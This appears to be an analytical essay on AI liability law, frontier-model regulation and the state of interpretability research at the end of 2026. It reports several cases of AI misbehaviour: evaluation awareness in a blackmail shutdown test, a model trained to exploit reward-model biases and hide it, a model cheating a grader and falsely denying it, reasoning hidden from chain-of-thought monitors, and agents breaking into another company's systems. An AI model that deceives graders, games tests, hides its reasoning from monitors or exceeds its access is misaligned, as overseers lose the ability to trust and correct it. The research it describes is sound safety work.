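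If the software missed 6 in 100 on her hospital's scanners instead of 30, the same arithmetic would give only a 2 in 6 chance that the scanner problem explains her case. The Directive doesn't put a number on "likely", but one in three would be hard to call likely, so she would probably lose. The presumption lowers the standard of proof without removing it, so when nobody can read the model, a claimant still needs statistics that make the defect a likely enough cause.

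If the model were readable, she might not need statistics. Engineers could find that this make of scanner leaves faint stripes on its images, and that a pattern of activations responding to the stripes suppresses the network's signal for a nodule. If the network flagged the nodule when they switched that pattern off and reran her scan, she would have shown why it missed the nodule the first time. Her case would then no longer depend on whether the miss rate was 6 or 30.

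But the engineers could find that the stripes had no effect on her scan, and that the network mistook the nodule for a blood vessel, as it would have on any scanner and as a competent radiologist might have. The company then has its rebuttal, and she loses a case she would have won at 30 in 100. Interpretability would make the results of such cases more accurate, but some claimants would be worse off.

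It also wouldn't settle whether treatment ten months earlier would have helped her. That is a question about cancer, and courts already face it when a human misreads a scan.

Article 10(4) is fairly cautious about assuming that models will stay opaque, because a court decides in each case whether the difficulties of proof are excessive. If models become easy to read, courts can presume less without an amendment to the Directive. The wording isn't specific to AI. Recital 48 also mentions the link between a medicine or food and an illness, so the drafters were treating unreadable models as one more source of difficulty in proving a claim.

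If only the manufacturer can afford to read its model, the company might argue that the difficulties are no longer excessive, although they still are for the claimant. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and recital 42 extends this to documents that the company creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. A new study of how the network processed her scan seems to go further than that. If courts agree, a company that never examines its own model will have no such study to disclose. But it will also have less evidence to rebut the presumption, so choosing not to examine the model wouldn't be entirely safe.

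### Faults outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so the refused borrower gets nothing. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national rules that require the claimant to prove fault. It would have covered many of these excluded harms, as well as claims against hospitals and other users of AI that had been careless.

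The Commission's stated reason was that opaque, complex and autonomous systems could make it excessively difficult, or even impossible, for victims to prove their claims. Suppose an employer breaks a duty to monitor its recruitment software, and the software rejects a candidate because of her sex. She may be able to prove the breach, and she knows that the rejection lost her the job. But she can't show that better monitoring would have changed the software's output, since that depends on what happened inside the model. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed that the breach influenced the output if this was reasonably likely.

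This presumption would have weakened as interpretability improved. For high-risk systems, defendants could have avoided it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so people with such claims must rely on national law.

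English lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for unintended harms caused by AI. The statement isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but courts may well consult it. The Taskforce accepted that opacity could make causation hard to prove but, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thought the difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other areas.

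There is some truth in this. English courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Another firm, Burges Salmon, notes that courts can instead ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the harm, or use the *Fairchild* exception. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed a cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and medical experts couldn't establish whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages from employers who had materially increased the risk. Judges have kept the exception narrow, so someone harmed by AI may not be able to rely on it, but it shows that a court can hold a defendant liable without knowing exactly how the harm came about.

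Claimants in negligence must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example, in which a developer of scan-reading software may owe this duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer could learn all of that from tests. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law warns that opacity may still make it hard to establish what was foreseeable, especially where several companies trained and adapted the system.

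Two months later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was much more pessimistic. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it concluded that it is unclear why AI systems produce the results they do, and that people often don't know AI has affected them. The committee lists the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm, a lack of transparency and a lack of effective remedies among the failings of existing protection. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Existing laws "are not directed to the actor that may be best placed" to find and avert the risk, according to a passage quoted by So (2026) in *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation*.

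The Taskforce and the committee may both be right, because the Taskforce asked what a court can do once someone brings a claim, whereas the committee also worried about people who never find out that they could bring one.

Some of what makes causes hard to trace lies outside the model. The law firm Enyo Law explains that nobody in the supply chain sees all of it, and that a model's developer may know little about how others use it. The missed nodule could have been the hospital's fault if, to save time, it had set the software to report only the most obvious growths. An expert could read the network perfectly and not discover this, but a record of the settings would show it immediately.

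The committee wants a new AI law, a single regulator and duties for everyone in the supply chain. The government had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Rules for the most powerful models

Liability rules apply only after someone has been harmed, which for some harms is too late. Legislators have also worked on prevention. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Only a few concern frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. The fear is that such a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or act against its developer's instructions in a way that nobody can stop.

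The European Union relies mainly on testing. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the company behind a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

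A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. A company that signs it decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests its model against that standard and reports to the Commission's AI Office. The company does not have to explain how the model works internally. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, when evaluating it, but access to a network is not enough to understand it.

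California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to publish a report when they release a new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law doesn't require a model to pass any tests.

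New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have required somebody to judge whether a model was safe enough, whereas the final law mostly requires companies to describe how they make that judgement.

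Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

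A power to block a model and a duty to get approval require different evidence. One test that finds something dangerous can be enough to block a model, but to approve it the regulator needs reason to think that nothing dangerous is there. No number of tests can establish that a model contains nothing dangerous, and interpretability researchers largely can't make that claim credibly either. The MONITOR Act would therefore depend heavily on what evidence the regulator accepted as good enough.

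The UK committee's proposals would raise the same difficulty if the government adopted them. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wants prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a ban on very powerful systems that risk causing widespread, very serious harm, including by evading human control. A regulator would have to decide whether a system could cause such harm before it had done so.

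### Crash tests and thalidomide

Most of these rules assume that testing a model shows how it will behave. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) deny this in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that test results predict future behavior only if you have a theory connecting the tested cases to the untested ones.

Stanovsky and colleagues' simplest example is the crash test, in which US regulators crash cars at about 56 km/h. A car that hits the same wall more slowly decelerates less, so by Newton's second law the force on it is smaller. A car that survives the test should therefore survive slower collisions too. Stanovsky and colleagues make a similar argument about drugs. Pharmacologists expect a patient's weight to affect the right dose, so they can test a drug on people of various weights and apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

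We have no such theory for a neural network, because we don't know which features of its input it relies on. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on a list that includes "Can you help me build a bomb?" and a harmless question about building a tent, and the toy responds correctly every time. But every dangerous request on the list contained the word "help", and the toy had learned to refuse only requests containing that word. It will still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks for them without saying "help".

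Researchers have found models that answered yes to any question containing "Do you see a". Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that we can't know whether a benchmark (a standard set of test cases), however large, indicates how a model will behave. Mathematical proof isn't a practical substitute, because even checking that a language model will begin a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is computationally intractable in general.

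We regulate medicines by their results, often without knowing how they work. Thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, is a good example, although Stanovsky and colleagues use it as a warning about regulation without proper measurement. They recount that the US regulator responded by demanding more rigorous trials and proof that drugs were safe and effective, which is evidence about outcomes. In 1998 the regulator approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy, 12 years before scientists identified the protein through which it causes birth defects.

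Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that drugs have unexplained side effects, but say that scientists can revise their theory of a drug when it causes harm, while deep learning has no theory to revise. This claim seems too strong. When researchers found the units that made CLIP identify an apple by the label on it instead of by the fruit, they could predict other mistakes of the same kind, which is a small piece of theory. More importantly, a good trial requires a fair sample rather than a theory of the mechanism.

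Suppose a regulator tests software on 3,000 lung scans picked at random from those hospitals will use it on, and the software makes no serious mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. This works however the network reaches its answers. The toy failed because the regulator's list was a poor sample of what children ask. A larger, more random list would probably have exposed the trick with "help".

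Stanovsky and colleagues have a better argument against benchmarks that developers use repeatedly. If a company keeps adjusting its model until it passes, the model may fit the quirks of the test. Regulators can reduce this problem by drawing new cases each time and keeping them secret. That does little for cases unlike any in the sample, such as scans from a machine that hospitals buy next year, so regulators would have to keep checking models after release, as drug regulators do.

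The reply is much weaker for frontier models. If people send a model a billion requests a day, a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 could mean almost a million failures a day. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a billion, a regulator would need about 3 billion random tests without a failure. Random tests also don't reflect the behavior of attackers, who search for requests that work, a problem drug trials don't have. Testing by outcome is therefore reasonable for the lung software but inadequate as a guarantee against rare catastrophes, although it may still be the best method available for them.

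Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate models according to their use. In dangerous uses, such as medical devices, a human would have to oversee the model and take responsibility for its output. In less serious ones, such as games, companies would put warning labels on their products. Unlike under the yearly-test clause, no test result would release a company from human oversight. But the proposal assumes that models will stay opaque. If researchers learned to read them well, hospitals would still have to pay people to approve outputs until someone changed the rule.

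A human overseer may not offer much protection in the meantime. A radiologist approved the lung scan, for example. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves warn that the overseer could become a "rubber stamp", and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) rejects the idea that a human's mere presence is meaningful involvement.

### Which rules need the science to succeed

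To serve the liability rules, interpretability would have to let experts trace a single harmful output to its cause well enough to convince a court. To serve the frontier rules, it would have to let them detect dangerous abilities or intentions that tests miss, and eventually rule them out.

| Rule | Relies mainly on | If interpretability succeeds | If it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure after an injury, then presumptions | Both sides can prove what happened, and courts presume less. | Claimants with strong statistics win; many others lose. |
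| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Testing behaviour | Companies examine internals as well as behaviour. | Companies run more tests but can't rule out rare failures. |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disclosure | The public learns what companies found inside their models, if companies choose to look. | The public learns which tests companies chose to run. |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Evaluations and a power to block | The regulator can block models for dangers that tests miss. | The regulator can block only the dangers that tests reveal. |
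| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before release | Companies can offer evidence that a danger is absent. | The regulator approves models on test results, or approves very few. |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Access for evaluators, and liability | Evaluators are in a position to use the new methods. | Evaluators watch the testing, and victims can still sue. |

A stall in interpretability research would weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act least, mainly because they guarantee so little. A company can publish its framework and report its incidents without understanding its model. But if interpretability succeeded, neither law would clearly oblige a company to use it, and a developer might prefer not to look for problems that it would then have to deal with. The European duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations could become stricter with that success, provided somebody decided that the new methods counted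 as state of the art.

The MONITOR Act is the most vulnerable to a stall in interpretability research. A strict regulator could refuse nearly every advanced model because no company could prove its model was safe, while a lenient one could approve them all based on tests that attackers would soon get around. The Product Liability Directive avoids that choice because a court rules on a single injury and needs to find only that a defect probably caused it.

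## How much of a model can researchers read at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, researchers can produce short, mostly accurate descriptions of most neurons in some large language models. They can also turn a model's activations into sentences, which are often informative and sometimes false. They can't explain most of what a large model does or show that it contains nothing dangerous. Reading what a model writes before it answers is the easiest way to follow its reasoning, but this method is becoming less dependable.

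### Cat faces and car fronts

Researchers first tried to read networks one unit, or neuron, at a time. They collected the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what those inputs had in common. Often the inputs shared a recognisable concept. But one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer.

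The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to track than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. For example, a network with two neurons could record "cat" as the activations (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" as (−0.5, −0.87). Plotted as arrows, these point in three evenly spaced directions. Later layers can distinguish the concepts by using both activations, unless all three concepts occur at once and cancel out. Someone who watches only the first neuron can't distinguish cars from trees, because both set it to −0.5.

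If networks work like this, researchers need to study the arrows rather than single neurons. They built sparse autoencoders to find the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of arrows, usually many more than there are neurons. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of just a few arrows that accurately reproduces the original. They then look at the texts or pictures in which each arrow appears, and name it.

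In 2023, interpreting individual neurons looked hopeless. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls two results from that year. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

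Sparse autoencoders gave researchers more material to study, but they miss some concepts unpredictably, and somebody still has to interpret each direction they find. The usual overall scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has captured anything complex that the network learned. Practical results were also mixed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites a benchmark in which plain instructions and further training often beat interpretability methods at changing a language model's behaviour.

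### From numbers to sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method that produces plain-English explanations of a model's activations (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The researchers first make two modified copies of the model they want to read.

Researchers run a text through the original model and record its activation at one token, which is a word or part of a word. In a large model, the activation is a list of thousands of numbers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, describes the list in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the list from those paragraphs alone. A program measures the error by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then adjusts the reconstructor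 to reduce the error, and adjusts the verbaliser to make the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

The idea is that a description which leaves out something important will make the reconstructor fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score each pair by dividing its average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. A perfect pair would score 1 and a useless one 0. Their pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructors failed to recover a fifth to two-fifths of the variation in the activations from the text.

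A description can score well without being true or even readable. In early trials, some pairs began producing garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. To check whether the final pairs had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before passing them on. The scores dropped only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

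They also tested whether a description was connected to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbaliser's description for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, had the reconstructor turn both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model ended the couplet with a mouse or something similar instead, although some of the lines were odd.

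### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders while checking Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

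In another case the researchers asked the model to do arithmetic with a software tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features found by a sparse autoencoder affect an answer, also showed that the earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

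A more general problem is that models can recognise tests. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and researchers see whether it blackmails him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was artificial, but the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, passing the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

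To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any token's description indicated a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be under test. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports individual rates of 16% in a test of whether the model would do destructive things such as deleting important files, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

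Nobody can check these rates against what the model registered, so the researchers tested them indirectly by changing how much the situation resembled a test. The rates generally fell when they rewrote the questions to look more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test". That is decent evidence that the method detects something real. But it doesn't show that 26% is accurate, because checking 20 or 200 tokens instead of 50 would have given a different figure. In the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than a simple reading of the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the relevant passage was often outside the 50 tokens checked.

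### A hidden motive

The most demanding trial used a version of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviour.

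Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected the chocolate with everything else.

This is real progress on a hard problem, though the trial was easier for the auditors than a real audit would be. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the relevant layer of the network, which earlier research had already located. Autoencoders that they trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive. When the auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, they did well by searching alone, and the autoencoders didn't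 improve their results. A regulator who had to choose between reading a model's activations and reading its training documents might do better with the documents.

### "Wearing my white jacket"

The descriptions contain some made-up claims. In the rabbit experiment, one included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such false claims, which further training didn't reduce. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

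A court would care about the verbaliser's claims about the model's reasoning, but these can't be checked against an original text the way an invented quotation can. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation never contained, much as a person can guess the end of a sentence. It also can't show which of the activation's thousands of numbers led to a given statement. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the text is highly plausible, but researchers have to establish its faithfulness separately each time. Anthropic's researchers treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they try to confirm by other means.

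A model may contain information that it can't put into words. For example, developers or attackers can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether their autoencoders would find dangerous information of this kind.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens of text for a single layer. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and a model that works on a programming task all day produces a much longer transcript than that.

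Other tools read a model's activations without relying on a language model to explain them. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses a fixed calculation at each layer to list the concepts that the model represents there. The calculation averages over many positions in a text, and some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they caution that the work is preliminary.

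### Ninety per cent

Cammarata, who now works at the start-up Goodfire, thinks researchers gave up on neurons too early. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he went back to the neuron that responded to cats and cars and concluded that it detected a V shape common to both. He also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that engineers have since adopted for reasons other than interpretability. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

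Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined two things at random.

He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main job. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can activate strongly. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He warns against relying too much on these numbers, because they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general.

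In November, Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. So the model relies mainly on its strong activations, which are the ones people find easiest to describe. The 2.9% is an average, though, and the increase could be larger on rare kinds of text.

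AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Tigges and colleagues also removed neurons and replaced their strong activations with simulated ones based on the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. They accept that some neurons have several functions, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

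The 95% figure measures how well descriptions distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from similar passages. The same accuracy would also be less useful for a rare concept. Suppose a neuron activates on 1 passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong for 5% of passages, both those that activate it and those that don't. Among 1,000 passages, the predictions would usually identify the right one, along with about 50 others.

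### A hundredth of one per cent

*MIT Technology Review* found two prominent sceptics, both quoted in *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Potts was speaking before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which answer only part of the complaint about a hunch. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a blogger's reply to both Goodfire papers, argues that the real test of a theory is whether it predicts behaviour in new situations. The results may depend on which texts Goodfire used, and might not hold for gibberish, attempts to trick the model or patterns that it has to learn on the spot.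 It is also unclear how far they apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. A simple check would be whether people can predict a model's response better with an explanation than from the prompt alone.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in positive results, too. It sells interpretability, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has been discussing a possible acquisition or partnership with it. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiments, which they can do because the Qwen models are open.

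Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons for which someone can say what they respond to. Hilton's figure covers the model's inner workings, including how the neurons affect one another and how they produce an answer together. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons. It also has components that are not neurons in this sense, such as attention, which moves information from one word to another.

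Suppose a refusal at the bank depended on 50 neurons, and researchers had a 90% chance of describing each one correctly, independently of the others. They would get all 50 right in only about 1 case in 200. They wouldn't always need all 50, but even with a complete set of correct descriptions, they would still have to work out how the neurons combined. In the toy network that did clock arithmetic, someone could have correctly labelled every neuron with the wave it responded to and still not have noticed that the network was adding.

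Naming the parts is still useful. Once researchers had found the neurons in CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name, they could predict that written labels would mislead the model. Goodfire's work may make many more such discoveries possible. But there is no agreed unit for "inner workings", so Hilton's figure looks more like an expert's rough judgement than a measurement, and lawmakers shouldn't write either number into law. Hilton's figure is the more relevant one for most legal purposes, because legal questions are usually about why a model did something or what it might do next, and rarely about what one neuron responds to.

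### What the model writes before it answers

Many language models write out a chain of thought, reasoning in words before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it, which is a much easier way to learn about a model's reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor the text for signs of intended misbehaviour. They also warned that this opportunity might be fragile, because developers could lose it through choices they made for other reasons.

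In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at controlling their written reasoning. This was reassuring at the time, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to hide anything in it.

By November OpenAI was much less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and rightly, since a model that can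 reason without writing may still write everything out. Even so, it concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The evidence from particular models agrees. In September, Constantin (2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI has since acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic's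 interpretability team has turned towards immediate safety work.

Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, and neither gains much by announcing that its models are harder to supervise. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

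The cause is awkward because it is closely tied to what developers want. A model that predicts text better does more in each pass through its layers, so it needs to write down fewer intermediate steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that better prediction and less need for written steps consistently go together, and wants every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models. The same post mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends data through the same layers several times before producing a word. This design lets a model compute more without producing text that researchers can read.

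Developers may be able to recover some of the readability that models' written reasoning is losing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that favours written reasoning that is informative about the model's eventual output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models tested. Earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor, for example by compressing it, but this was done deliberately in experiments. The method may work less well on a model that no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

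Lawyers have started to take an interest in whether people can scrutinise models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) discusses this and similar incidents and argues that developers must not make models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. After such an incident, the agents' written reasoning is the closest thing investigators have to a record of why the agents acted. If agents do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators will need to examine activations instead, using tools that are slower and more expensive and tend to produce false explanations.

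### In the hands of an applicant, a court or a regulator

Suppose the lender from earlier uses a language model that reads the whole loan application, including a letter from the applicant. The form doesn't ask her sex, but the letter makes it fairly obvious. Natural language autoencoders can show that a model has detected this kind of information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' descriptions reveal a user's gender or occupation when the text implies it. Such a description wouldn't prove that her sex affected the refusal, but she would know what to test. The lender could then rewrite the letter so that it appears to come from a man and run the application again. The weak point of Doshi-Velez and colleagues' rerun test was knowing which factor to ask about, so the new methods could already help someone contest a decision if the lender cooperates.

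Proving cause in court requires more. The investigation into the stray Russian answers is the best example so far of the evidence a claimant would want. Researchers started with descriptions of activations, then ran an experiment on the wording, and finally found faulty examples in the training data. A judge could follow each step, and the training examples would persuade even someone who distrusted the descriptions. The descriptions alone would be easy to challenge in cross-examination, because the other side's lawyer could discredit them by reading out the line about the white jacket.

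The researchers in that case also had full access to their own company's model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that most interpretability methods need the weights and activations. A claimant would therefore need a court order or a cooperative defendant. The patient with the missed nodule also couldn't use natural language autoencoders, because they start from copies of a language model and a network that only classifies scans can't write text. Her experts would have to look for the stripe-detecting pattern with other tools. Cammarata's results on image networks offer some hope that they could find it.

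*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* lists system-level summaries as what policymakers and auditors need for public accountability. Researchers can now help developers include in such a summary how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and developers could publish this alongside the test results. Readers of the reports that California's SB 53 requires would be better informed if they knew when a reassuring result came from a test the model had often seemed to recognise.

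Verifying safety remains the hardest of the four. Regulators can use these methods to find some dangers that tests miss. Anthropic did this when it examined a training task in which its Mythos Preview model had cheated. The task prohibited a programming shortcut called a macro. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't, and the descriptions indicated that it had done so to mislead the grader. None of this appeared in its written output. A regulator with that evidence could reasonably demand changes or block a release.

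But in May 2026 *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* said that the problem of showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism was largely unsolved even for open models, so more access wouldn't be enough. The hidden-motive trial illustrates how much progress is still needed. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit would find the motive 15% of the time if there is one and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive falls only from 50% to about 46%. Ten such audits would lower it to about 16% if each had an independent chance of finding the motive. They probably wouldn't, because a motive that the model can't put into words could escape all ten.

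## Is there a reason in principle why models should stay opaque?

Better tools could remove many of the limits that interpretability researchers faced in 2026. Some writers think that other limits are permanent, because of how networks come about, what companies gain from secrecy or how much a person can understand. If they are right, lawmakers can assume opacity without gambling on how the research turns out. Rudin thinks almost the opposite, that people often choose an opaque model for an important decision when a readable one would have done as well.

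### Grown rather than designed

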